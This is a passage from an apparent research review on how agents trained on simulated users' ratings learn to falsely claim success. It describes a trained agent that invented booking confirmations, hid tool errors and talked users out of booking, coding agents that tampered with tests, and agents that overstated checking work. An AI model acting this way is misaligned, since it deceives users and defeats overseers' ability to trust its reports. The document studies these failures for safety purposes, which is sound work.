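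Part of this signal may come from how Advani chose the examples. A failed run counted as a false success only if its closing message contained completion language, while a real success could end in any words. The classifier might have learned this selection rule. To test this, Advani removed the 30 most useful words and phrases, and the AUROC fell by only 0.001. But that test used a random split of the runs, so the classifier could still have recognized particular tasks.

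If the signal is real, it could be strong enough to change the incentive. In one test, a classifier flagged a tenth of runs and caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught only 13% when flagging the same share. Half of the classifier's flags were wrong, so it also flagged about 5% of the real successes. A simulated user that rejected every flagged claim and accepted the others would accept about 28% of false claims and 95% of true ones. Honest reports would then get more reward on average than false ones, as long as the reward for an honest failure report was between 0.28 and 0.95.

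But the classifiers don't transfer well. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.7. A classifier trained on 2024 agents scored 0.73 on newer ones. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83.

The rewriting experiment also casts doubt on how well the classifier would handle agents that changed their wording. After GPT-4o rewrote 50 honest failures as confident false claims, Advani counted 10 "flips" (20%), runs that the classifier now rated more likely than not to be false successes. Those ratings were correct, because all 50 rewritten runs were false successes. If the classifier flagged only those 10, it missed the other 40.

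Training against the classifier would test it harder than one round of rewriting. As the agent's wording changed, the developer would need new labeled examples and would have to check what happened in the backend to label them. A developer who can check the backend for every training task could use the result as the reward and wouldn't need the classifier. The classifier is more useful to a developer who can check only a few hundred conversations by hand, provided they keep checking throughout training.

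## What happened when models were trained on feedback from users who could not check

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the argument about rewards most directly, in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained an agent on a simulated user's ratings in nearly the same situation as the refund agent's, with a tool error that the user couldn't see. The agent learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through.

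### How the training worked

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 12,800 opening dialogues for the experiment, 3,200 each about events, flights, hotels and restaurants. In each one, the user asks for a booking, the agent asks for details, the user supplies them, and the agent calls a tool that returns an error. The agent in training then takes over and has to decide what to tell the user. In the published examples, the tool only searches for restaurants, flights or events, so the agent would have had no booking to confirm even if the call had worked.

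The agent's prompt forbids ticket details that didn't come from a successful tool call. But it also hints that the agent could make them up without the user noticing, by saying that the user "cannot see error messages" and won't know about an error unless the agent mentions it. The prompt also says that the agent's primary goal is to give users a great experience.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, plays both the agent and the user. One prompt has it write the user's reply, and another has it rate the agent's latest message from 1 to 10. The rating prompt instructs the model to take the user's perspective and says that long, repetitive responses are bad and that "The user doesn't like errors," but it doesn't mention whether a booking exists.

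Williams and colleagues average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rater assigns to each, instead of using the single number it would write. A rater that put 60% on 8 and 40% on 9 would give 8.4. A dialogue's score is the average over the agent's turns, and the booking task has at most two of these.

In each round of training, the top sixteenth of dialogues get a thumbs up, the bottom sixteenth get a thumbs down, and the rest play no part. Out of 160 dialogues, that makes ten of each. (Williams and colleagues first tried asking the rater for occasional thumbs directly, but models were very bad at following that instruction.)

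The training method is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO. RLHF needs comparisons between pairs of attempts, but companies mostly collect isolated thumbs up and thumbs down from users, and KTO can learn from those. For each message, it tracks

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under a reference model)

Training raises r for messages from thumbs-up dialogues and lowers it for messages from thumbs-down dialogues. The adjustment shrinks once r is far from a baseline, which limits the effect of any one example. The updated model then talks to a fresh set of users, and the process repeats.

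Unlike GRPO, this procedure compares dialogues with different users and ignores how far apart their scores are. If false completion claims scored 8.1 and honest failure reports scored 8.0, the false claims could still fill the thumbs-up group. A designer would therefore gain little by making the rater score honest reports almost as high as claims of success.

The procedure can also amplify rare behavior quickly. Suppose an agent falsely confirms a booking in 1% of dialogues and those dialogues get the highest ratings. Among 160 dialogues, an average of 1.6 would contain a false confirmation, making up 16% of the ten thumbs-up examples. If the next version of the agent copied those examples exactly, it would falsely confirm a booking in about 26 of the next 160 dialogues, more than enough to fill all ten places. Real training is less exact, but false confirmations could still become common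 much faster than under GRPO, for which Rad and colleagues' equation predicts a slow start.

### What the agent learned

Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's behavior in the booking task was almost entirely acceptable. Within a few rounds it began to mislead users, and its behavior became more extreme as training continued. GPT-4o-mini scored the dialogues for whether the agent mentioned that the booking call had failed, pretended that it had worked, or discouraged the user from booking. The agent learned to stop acknowledging the error and to claim success. These results come from the version of the model with the highest reward, which a developer watching user ratings would choose.

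No user got a booking, because the tool never worked. The ratings still rose, so the whole increase in reward came from what the agent wrote.

In one dialogue, a couple wanted a table at a rooftop restaurant for their anniversary. The tool returned a message that the reservation system was unavailable, with a warning not to provide false information. The trained agent told the couple it had "successfully booked a table" for Friday, September 13th at 7:30 PM.

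False completion claims like this were one of the agent's three main ways of avoiding a bad rating. The other two concealed the failure without claiming completion. The agent cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather, or it carried on as if it had never called the tool, for example by asking for more details.

The agent's written reasoning suggests that it hadn't simply overlooked the error. In a separate test, Williams and colleagues let the agent write private notes before replying to a user who wanted to fly to Bali. Before training, the agent planned in its notes to apologize for the error. After training, it planned to leave the error out of its reply, writing that "mentioning the error is not helpful." The agent had not written such notes during training. When it wrote them in the test, it typically stopped inventing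 information but still didn't mention the failure. A model's notes don't always reflect how it reached its answer, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

The habit could also come from training on a different task. Williams and colleagues trained another model to advise users who were unsure about doing something risky, such as gambling or skipping medication. When they tested it on the booking task, it consistently lied about bookings. Companies that train general assistants on user satisfaction and then give them tools might therefore end up with agents that falsely claim to have completed tasks, even if the agents never practiced booking in training.

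Standard safety tests didn't reveal the change. The model trained on bookings scored 0.14 and 0.31 on two measures of sycophancy and 0.12 on a measure of toxicity, the same as before training. That isn't very surprising, since none of those tests involves a failed tool call. But a developer who relied on them would have seen better user ratings and no new problems.

The results don't seem to depend on one model or one training method. Problematic behavior also rose significantly in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues trained only on the best-rated dialogues, without thumbs-down examples, and got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

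### Filtering out the lies

Williams and colleagues tried to remove the harm while keeping the user ratings. One approach was to mix in data from ordinary safety training, but this helped little in their experiments, even when that data made up 75% of the training data.

Williams and colleagues' more promising approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read the dialogues and veto any in which the agent behaved harmfully, so that the agent wouldn't learn from them. They tried versions with a general instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale, as well as one that used the vetoed dialogues as thumbs-down examples, but none was clearly best.

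For bookings, the filter had access to the tool calls and errors, and its prompt listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. It stopped the agent from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, conference version) shows how three versions of the agent responded to the same user. He wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried that the subtitles would be tiring. The tool had returned an error.

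| Version of the agent | Its message to the user |
|---|---|
| Before training | There is a slight technical issue, and it will try again |
| Trained on ratings | It has retrieved the details, and a pass for June 23rd to 25th costs $50 |
| Trained on ratings with the filter | Subtitles can be tiring, so why not try a shorter film or a trailer before buying tickets? |

The last message contains no false statement about the booking system, and a reader who hadn't seen the error might think it considerate. It could also defeat a state check, which is a better test than the simulated user's rating. If the user decides not to go, he no longer wants a booking, so a check based on his final request would pass even though no booking was made.

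In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll says that filtering only slightly reduced overall harm in the booking task. This fits the paper's finding that the lies stopped but discouragement replaced them. He compares the process to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each fix and the behavior returns in a subtler form.

This is partly because the rating prompt still made the simulated user dislike errors, so an honest failure report earned a poor rating even after the filter removed false completion claims. The agent did best with a message that avoided admitting failure without making a false claim the filter would catch. Williams and colleagues don't report a run in which the simulated user valued honest reports, which would be a natural change to combine with a filter.

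Misleading messages also remained common among the booking dialogues that the filter passed, because it often failed to recognize subtle discouragement. In the setting where users discussed personal problems such as addiction, it removed most of the harmful dialogues, but the agent became harmful anyway. In a post about the work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers suggest that the agent may have extrapolated from the dialogues that passed. If slightly worse messages consistently earn higher ratings among these, the agent may go on to produce much worse ones. If so, even catching every false completion claim might not be enough, since vague reassurance could still earn higher ratings than a clear admission of failure.

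### Users who differ

In the booking task, every simulated user was equally easy to fool, because none could see the tool calls. Williams and colleagues used the conversations about personal problems to study a mix of users. Some rewarded the agent for endorsing a harmful plan, and others rewarded it for sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful endorsements, the agent learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to treat the rest normally.

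The agent could tell the two kinds of user apart even with very little information. In one version, they sent identical opening messages, so the agent had to rely on their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded it for doing so, and in 20% of conversations with the others.

A developer who let only some simulated customers check their accounts might run into the same problem. If those customers wrote differently from the rest, the agent could learn to report honestly to them and lie to everyone else. Nobody has shown this for refunds, but the risk would be a reason to make the two groups indistinguishable until the agent has made its claim.

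### How much the experiment proves

The experiment supports the empirical parts of the argument. The simulated user preferred false claims to admissions of failure, the agent made false claims often enough for training to reinforce them, and training made them more common. But several features of the design made this outcome likely.

Most importantly, the tool always failed. The gain from lying in the earlier formula, (1 − p)(a − h), is largest when the tool never works. Constant failure also meant that the agent could not earn a good rating honestly by completing the task.

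When a tool never works, researchers can't tell exactly what the agent learned. An agent that confirms every booking may have learned to hide errors, or it may have learned to ignore the tool and always write a cheerful confirmation. With a tool that sometimes worked, researchers could distinguish the two, for example by checking whether the agent still passed on correct details after a successful call.

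It is hard to predict how this training method would behave with such a tool. Suppose the tool worked in 128 of 160 dialogues and the agent reported honestly every time. The ten thumbs-down examples would probably all be honest failure reports, so training would discourage honesty. But the ten thumbs-up examples would all be confirmations of successful calls, which might teach the agent to confirm only when the tool had worked. Under GRPO, a group of equally rated honest reports would not affect training.

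The prompts also contributed to the result. The agent was told that users couldn't see errors, and the rater was told that users disliked them. The second line is plausible, since real customers probably do dislike errors, but it largely determines in advance whether the simulated user prefers a false claim to an honest report. Without runs that omit each line, it isn't clear how much either contributed.

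The models are also small and date from 2024. Newer models may start out more honest about tool errors, which would give training less dishonesty to reinforce, but they may be better at finding messages that please a rater. The conversations were short too. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten turns, but it was unstable and didn't make the agent significantly more harmful than training over one or two.

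Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a booking tool that consistently fails is unrealistic. They aimed to show that such behavior can emerge in plausible settings, and they say that measuring how often it does would require experiments in real use. The possibility is still a good reason for a developer to test for this behavior before deciding whether to reward an agent based on a simulated user's verdict.

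### Feedback from people

Some evidence suggests that people can be misled in a similar way. Williams and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead their raters. The raters then gave incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions. Because those models answered questions rather than reporting on backend actions, the study supports the general mechanism more than the specific claim about refunds.

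Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater. That makes sense for personal weaknesses, but a paid rater who sees only the messages is no better able than a user to check the agent's claims.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) takes a more favorable view of user feedback. The team behind the Qwen models trained coding agents on signals from real users' comments and behavior. Results improved significantly on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. The team calls users the most faithful verifiers and considers their feedback relatively robust because it reflects whether the work was useful to them.

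This is consistent with the booking experiment, because the users differed in whether they could check the result before giving feedback. A programmer can run the code and complain when it crashes. The refund customer could give equally useful feedback after looking at a bank statement, but a rating at the end of the chat comes before they can check.

*The Verification Horizon* also describes a more successful attempt to stop cheating. When software tests supplied the reward, some agents passed them through shortcuts such as looking up the original fix or tampering with the tests. The team added a filter for badly specified tasks and monitored the agents' actions. Across three versions of a coding benchmark, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

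One likely reason this worked better than the booking filter is that a coding agent that couldn't cheat could still earn the reward honestly, by fixing the bug. The booking agent could never make the booking, and telling the truth earned it a bad rating.

### Recent training of tool-using agents

Current work on customer service agents mostly avoids the problem by rewarding outcomes. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 tasks with real databases and trained an agent on them. They warn that when a language model judges success, agents may learn to hold convincing conversations without making the right changes. They cite other research for this claim and don't test it themselves.

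Their reward measures how much closer each action brings the database to its required final state. If a customer wants to cancel three similar orders, each correct cancellation adds about a third of the total reward, and an action that breaks a company rule incurs a penalty. If the agent writes "all done" after two cancellations, it gets no extra reward. After training first on successful examples and then with this reward, the agent completed 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the original model.

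That is strong evidence that training on outcomes can produce agents that do the work. Zeng and colleagues didn't train a second agent with the simulated user's verdict as the reward, so the result doesn't show what would have happened in that case. Their reward, like MUA-RL's, ignores what the agent tells the customer, so it doesn't teach honesty directly.

Bao and colleagues came closer to rewarding accurate reporting when they trained agents with simulated users and tried a bonus for keeping an accurate written record of the state of the task. Among attempts at the same task, the record's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with success (−0.07 to 0.04), so the bonus mostly added noise. When the agents wrote the record only once, after the conversation, they learned to write it well but didn't get better at the task.

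Bao and colleagues wanted higher success rates, so the idea failed for their purpose. The result is still mildly encouraging for a developer worried about false completion claims, because it suggests that an agent can learn to write accurate records even when its task performance doesn't improve. But the scorer has to know the correct answer, and a simulated user without backend access doesn't know it.

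Some recent systems train tool-using agents on a language model's verdict. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, the model gives a reward of 0 or 1, and its prompt requires a 0 if the agent wrote a malformed tool call. The grader therefore has to look at the tool calls, which a customer wouldn't see.

No published experiment seems to have trained a current model on the verdicts of simulated users who see only its messages, given it tools that sometimes work, and compared those verdicts with actual success. Such an experiment could use a simulated booking tool that succeeds on some calls and fails on others, and researchers could check the agent's claims against the tool's log. Tang and colleagues argue that simulated tools only need to give reasonable and consistent results, since an agent can learn to use a weather tool properly even if the weather is made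 up.

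## Which tasks are most exposed

The booking agents that Williams and colleagues trained had a lot to gain from lying, because their tool never worked and their users couldn't see the outcome. In many other tasks, an agent has much less to gain from lying because the user can see the result. For example, a customer who asks for a birthday poem will notice if the agent claims to have written one but hasn't.

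When the simulated user's verdict is the reward, a task's exposure is how much reward an agent can gain by falsely claiming to have completed it. The gain from lying is (1 − p)(a − h), where, as before, p is the chance that the action works and h is the average reward for an honest failure report. Earlier, a was the acceptance rate for all completion claims, because the simulated user couldn't tell true claims from false ones. On some tasks it can, so here a is the share of false claims that it accepts.

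### What makes a false claim pay

Exposure rises with 1 − p, so it is higher for actions that often fail or that company policy forbids. Customer service agents get many requests for forbidden actions. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) prints the complete rules for its simulated airline and shop. The airline's agent can't change a basic economy flight, remove a checked bag or add insurance to an existing booking. It can cancel a booking only if the customer made it in the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. The shop's agent can cancel an order only while it is pending. When a customer asks for something these rules forbid, p is 0 for an agent that obeys them.

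When a customer asks for something the rules forbid, the agent can also please them by breaking the rules. The airline's cancellation tool doesn't check the rules, so an agent could cancel a ticket it shouldn't and truthfully say that it had. A reward based on the customer's verdict would reinforce this as well as false claims. If the tool enforced the rules, the agent could please the customer only by falsely claiming that it had canceled the ticket.

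The acceptance rate for false claims depends on what the simulated user can find out before it gives its verdict. Four features of a task keep that rate high:

- The result lies in a record that only the agent can reach. In τ²-bench's airline and retail domains, the agent has 12 or 13 tools for reading and changing records, and the user has none.
- The conversation contains nothing the customer can use. A customer can judge a recipe or a translation by reading it, but for a cancellation she has only the agent's word.
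- The effect comes after the episode ends, as with a reminder for next Tuesday.
- The false claim is easy to word. "Your refund is processed" needs no facts beyond the request itself, whereas a false claim to have compared five insurance quotes needs five believable prices.

When an action takes days to have a visible effect, a simulated customer can miss a false claim even if she checks. τ²-bench's shop refunds gift cards immediately, but refunds to any other payment method take 5 to 7 business days. If a simulated customer could see her gift card balance, she could catch a false refund claim immediately. Seeing her bank balance wouldn't help, because the money wouldn't have arrived yet even if the agent had issued the refund.

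When a success claim is easy to word, agents also make false claims more often, which gives training more of them to reinforce. In AppWorld, where an agent only has to record "success" or "fail", Advani found that two of the four agent designs recorded "success" 2,602 times and never recorded "fail", regardless of the outcome.

The last feature is how badly the customer takes an admission of failure. A customer told that her $120 isn't coming back will probably give a poor rating, but one told that the agent couldn't add a note to her account may hardly care. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of refund requests fail or are forbidden, the simulated user accepts 95% of false claims, and an honest failure report earns 0.10. The gain from lying is 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.10), or about 0.43. If only 2% of account notes fail and an honest report earns 0.60, the gain is 0.02 × (0.95 − 0.60), or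 0.007. The refund is about sixty times more exposed, even though the customer can't see the result of either task.

The formula overstates the importance of h under GRPO, however, if the rewards are ratings. Take eight attempts at an account note that can't be added, with two lies earning 0.95 each and six honest reports earning 0.60 each. The advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as when honest reports earned nothing, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and the size of the gap cancels out. A failed note would therefore push the agent towards lying as hard as a failed refund would. It would just happen much less often. (With yes-or-no verdicts the gap does matter, since an honest report would then earn the full reward 60% of the time.)

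### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970. A buyer can judge a search good before paying, as with the color of a shirt, but can judge an experience good only by using it, as with a restaurant meal. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. Car repairs are the standard example, because a driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

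The term covers two kinds of ignorance. According to *The Economics of Credence Goods*, customers can't tell whether what they received was what they needed, and in some cases they can't even tell what they received. The refund customer knows exactly what she needs, but she can't tell whether she received it, at least until her bank statement arrives.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with common advice about this second problem. When a mechanic says he has to replace a part, the customer should ask him to put the old one in the trunk, so that he can't charge for a replacement he never made. Such a charge is the closest parallel in this literature to a false completion claim.

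A real customer who is promised a refund learns within days whether the money arrived, and if it didn't, she can complain, dispute the charge or shop elsewhere. A simulated customer never finds out, because the episode ends when the agent claims to have issued the refund. In economic terms, simulation turns the refund from an experience good, which customers can judge once they've had it, into a credence good, which they can't judge even then.

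Simulated users cannot check whether a cancellation, address change or reminder went through, though a real customer would eventually find out. Some other tasks are credence goods, which even real customers cannot reliably judge afterward. If an agent says it has passed a complaint to a manager, the customer may never learn whether anyone read it, so even feedback collected months later would be a poor guide.

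The economic models also suggest what happens when a customer can check nothing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe two protections:

- Under verifiability, the customer can confirm which repair the mechanic performed. This prevents charges for imaginary work, but the mechanic can still sell her a repair she didn't need.
- Under liability, the mechanic has to leave her with a working car. This prevents him from doing too little, but he can still make a cheap repair and charge for an expensive one.

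Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that every earlier model of credence goods assumed one protection or the other. A simulated user that sees only messages has neither, because it can't see the tool call or the refund. A mechanic with such a customer would earn the most by doing nothing and charging for the full repair. Once the refund agent was penalized for using the tool, its best strategy was much the same.

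A task may still be exposed when users can check that the result works. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) model two competing garages whose customers refuse to pay unless the car works. They prove that some fraud persists because customers can't tell whether a repair was necessary. They also cite a field experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took passengers who knew less about the route on significantly longer detours. Exposure may also depend on the user, since the agents that Williams and colleagues trained learned to treat users differently according to what each would reward.

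The comparison has limits. Mechanics can worry about their reputation or a lawsuit, and an agent in training has no such worries.

### Eleven tasks compared

The ratings below are judgments based on these features, since nobody has measured exposure directly. They assume that the simulated user can run the code and test the phone but otherwise sees only the agent's messages.

| Task | Chance of failure or refusal | What the simulated user can check | When a real customer finds out | Exposure |
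|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to a bank card | High, policy often forbids it | Nothing | Within about a week | Very high |
| Cancellation of an order or booking | High, policy often forbids it | Nothing | When the parcel or bill arrives | Very high |
| Complaint escalated | Moderate | Nothing | Perhaps never | High |
| Product return started | Moderate, some items don't qualify | Nothing | When no return instructions arrive | High |
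| Address change | Moderate, the order may have shipped | Nothing | When a parcel goes astray | High |
| Reminder set | Low | Nothing | When it doesn't go off | Moderate |
| Note added to account | Low | Nothing | Perhaps never | Moderate |
| Report that claims sources were checked | High if the work is long | The text, but not the checking | When an error surfaces, if ever | Mixed |
| Code the user runs | High | Whether it works when run | Within minutes | Low |
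| Phone repair the user can test | High | Whether the phone works | At once | Low |
| A text the user reads | Low | The whole text | At once | Very low |

Code and phone repairs rank low, despite failing often, because the user can catch most false claims. If the simulated user accepted only 5% of false claims about a phone repair and gave honest failure reports a score of 0.10, a − h would be negative, and a high failure rate would only increase the expected score the agent loses by lying.

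These two ratings depend on the simulated user having a working phone or a computer, and many simulated users have neither. If a simulated user can only exchange messages, it can't look at its phone's screen to see whether the signal has returned. For that user, "Your service is back" is as hard to check as "Your refund is processed", so the repair belongs among the most exposed tasks. A designer who borrows a task from real life could easily overlook this, because a real customer would be holding the phone.

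Simulated users can also miss an agent's careless mistakes. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tests how agents cope with websites that have been tampered with. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and received a forged success response. It declared the task finished without checking the order status, which would have shown that the return had not gone through. This was an honest mistake, but a simulated customer would have accepted the claim either way, so a reward based on the customer's verdict would give the agent no reason to check the order status next time. If each extra step carried a penalty, training would discourage checking.

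In runs with tampering, agents often declared themselves finished when they had failed. Four of the six text-based agents declared themselves finished in 99–100% of these runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did so in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of those had failed too.

### Two tasks that are hard to place

Suppose a user asks for a report on a set of documents, and the report ends with "I checked every source." The user can read the report and judge its clarity, its structure and whether it answers the question, so exposure for that part of the task is low. Exposure is higher for the claim about checking, because a skipped document leaves no visible gap in the text. A real reader may never notice the omission either, so the checking is a credence good, meaning one whose quality the recipient can't verify even after receiving it, for both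 real and simulated users.

In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues had agents review files containing planted defects. The agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't.

In these reviews, agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8% of the defects, compared with 58.2% for agents that falsely claimed a complete one. The honest agents may have had larger gaps to admit. Because their reports both admitted unfinished work and contained fewer findings, a simulated user who judged the reviews by their contents would probably rate the honest agents lower.

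Even a true claim about checking can mislead. In 17.8% of the runs that covered every file by OverclaimBench's lenient standard, the agent read less than half of the lines. After such a run, the agent could truthfully write "I looked at every file", but the user would learn little about how carefully it had looked.

Coding tasks seem less exposed, because the user can run the code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to fix a database that was missing its tables. The agent edited the code and said the tables would now exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. When the developer challenged it, the agent found that its new routine discarded every command it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment.

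The developer's test exposed the false claim, but anyone judging the task before the restart would have missed it. When a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, as here, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user messages and almost 13 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% of randomly chosen messages from other conversations. A reward based on the mood at the end of the agent's first report would have reflected almost none of this extra work and dissatisfaction.

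Running code checks only some of what an agent says about it. A program that starts without errors can still fail on unusual inputs, and the user can't tell by running it whether the agent tested it as claimed. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports. This suggests that agents often misreport work that a user could test, but the figure isn't a rate of false completion claims, because some of the claims were about explanations or evidence rather than whether the work was finished.

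### The telecom contrast

The best available test of the ranking is Advani's breakdown of τ²-bench runs by domain. It is indirect because it measures how often already trained agents made false claims, not how many more they would make if trained on simulated users' verdicts. But if false claims persist more easily where users can't check them, the breakdown should show higher rates in those domains.

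| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of failures. Advani's text gives the retail figure as 48%. The telecom figure represents only 15 runs. Agents also failed about half as often in telecom, so the gap is even wider as a share of all runs. About 10% of airline and retail runs ended in a false success, compared with 0.4% of telecom runs.

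The ranking predicts this pattern, because airline and retail customers can't see whether a booking, cancellation or refund went through, while telecom customers can check whether their phone works.

That phone is part of a design Barres and colleagues call dual control, in which the agent and the simulated user can both act on the environment. The telecom user has 15 tools for reading the state of a simulated phone and 15 for changing it. On each turn, either the agent or the user sends a message or calls a tool, and only the one that called the tool sees the result. The user's prompt forbids making up tool results.

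In one task, the customer's phone shows "No Service" because it is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. His instructions are to consider the problem resolved when the status bar shows a signal. The agent first asks him to turn off airplane mode. He does, and reports that there is still no signal. The agent then has him check the SIM card and reinsert it. The status bar now shows an excellent 5G signal, so he thanks the agent and ends the conversation. If the agent had announced after the first step that his service was back, he could have seen from the status bar that this was false.

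The phone can also show what the agent did in the company's systems. When an agent enables roaming on a customer's line, the simulated phone can then roam. If the agent falsely claimed to have enabled it, a traveling customer would still have no data.

In τ²-bench, the prompt tells the simulated user to call a tool only when the agent has asked for it. An agent that said "I've fixed this on our side" without asking the customer to look might therefore avoid having the claim checked. This would be a weakness if the user's verdict were the reward, but τ²-bench scores telecom tasks by the final state of the environment.

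It is also unclear how the phone would have kept false successes down. Agents may be more honest with users who can check their claims, or they may make just as many false claims and be corrected. Advani's labels depend on the closing message, so an early "You're all set" wouldn't count if the customer replied that he still had no signal and the agent then admitted the problem wasn't fixed.

### Why one domain can't establish the cause

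Advani treats the contrast as an observation, not proof that checking reduces false success, because telecom is the only dual-control domain in the data. Telecom also differs from the other two domains in several ways that could lower its false-success rate even if the user's view of the phone had no effect.

Telecom tasks give an agent fewer opportunities to misreport its own actions than refund tasks do. In the "No Service" telecom task, the customer performs both repairs himself, so an agent that says "Please reinsert your SIM card" hasn't claimed to have done anything. A refund agent has to issue the refund itself and tell the customer whether it did.

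An agent that fails to make a repair also has an obvious way to end the conversation honestly. Under the telecom instructions, the agent must try every possible fix before transferring the customer to a human, so an agent that runs out of fixes will naturally announce a transfer. Advani's text patterns classify that announcement as an honest failure. Airline and retail agents can transfer customers too, but they must refuse requests that their rules forbid.

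The domains also have different failure criteria. A telecom run fails if the phone problem remains, while an airline or retail run can fail because the agent changed the wrong item. In that case, the patterns can wrongly count a truthful report of the change as a false success.

Mistakes by the simulated user could have the same effect. Human reviewers in a study by Barres and colleagues found user errors serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. If a simulated customer asks for the wrong flight and the agent books it, the run fails even though "Your flight has been booked" is true.

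More telecom runs wouldn't solve this, because the uncertainty comes from having a single domain in which so much changed at once. If the 442 failures were independent, sampling error would put the true rate between about 2% and 6%, far below 45%. The other differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the data can't rule that out. A cleaner comparison would keep the airline tasks, rules and scoring the same and let only some of the simulated customers look up their bookings. Barres and colleagues hadn't tried giving tools to airline or retail users.

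### Differences between apps and difficulty levels

Among failed AppWorld runs with a recorded status, Advani found that agents recorded success in 94.5% of those involving Spotify, 91.9% of those involving the note-taking app SimpleNote, and 65.2% of those involving Amazon.

AppWorld has no simulated user who reads the agent's messages and decides whether to believe them, so its figures can't show whether false claims are more common when a user can't check them. Shopping tasks have the lowest rate even though they involve orders and payments, but for this reason that result doesn't contradict the ranking.

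Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide on Amazon, where the agent places orders and makes payments, than on Spotify, where many tasks mostly involve reading. But the runs had no user to hide failure from, so a simpler explanation is that the agent is more likely to notice failure on Amazon. A failed order usually produces an error, while an agent that misreads a playlist gets no error and may sincerely record success. The runs offer some support for this, because repeated attempts to place an Amazon order were among the strongest signs that an agent would record failure.

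If that is right, training on verdicts may not add the most false reports on the tasks that had the most before training. Agents may misreport a playlist because they don't know they are wrong. But when a refund returns an error, the agent knows it has failed and can admit this or hide it, and the reward affects which it chooses.

The rate of false success also fell as tasks got harder, from 88.2% of failures at the easiest level to 76.0% at the middle level and 70.1% at the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely recorded success averaged 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that recorded failure. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely recorded success made more calls, averaging 51 compared with 34. They seem to have stopped too early on easy tasks, but to have worked for a long time on hard ones before claiming success.

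These are shares of failures, so they leave out how often agents fail (the 1 − p in the formula). Suppose agents failed 10 of 100 easy tasks and 60 of 100 hard ones. At Advani's rates, they would falsely record success on about 9 of the easy tasks and 42 of the hard ones. A developer deciding which tasks to worry about would need false successes as a share of all tasks, and by that measure hard tasks could easily be more exposed.

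## Letting the simulated user see the outcome

The customer in τ²-bench's telecom tasks can catch a false claim by looking at his phone. A simulated customer waiting for a $120 refund has nothing similar to check, but a designer could let him look up the order, receive a message from the shop's own systems, or wait until the money is due and check then. He would then not have to rely on what the agent writes to judge whether the task succeeded.

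### Ways to show the customer a refund

Suppose the simulated user has a tool that returns the current entry for its order. The agent writes "Your refund is processed", the user calls the tool, and the entry reads "Paid $120, refunded $0". The user can now object, which gives the agent a chance to try again or admit the failure. If nothing changes, the user can give a poor rating.

*VISTA* (Lu, Shea et al., 2026) describes a toolkit whose simulated users have tools like this. In tests of an online education company's support agent, the simulated customer can look up its account and orders, log in, launch an exam, and try to reschedule or cancel a test.

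These tools are mock-ups, which keeps the evaluation away from the company's live systems, so their output may not reflect what the agent did. When a customer wants to reschedule a test, for example, the tool picks one of five problems at random, such as a missing button or a lack of free slots. This works for Lu and colleagues, who want to see how agents handle varied problems and don't use the customer's opinion as a reward. But a refund look-up that worked this way could show no refund after the agent had issued one. To serve as a check, the look-up has to read the same database that the agent's refund tool writes to.

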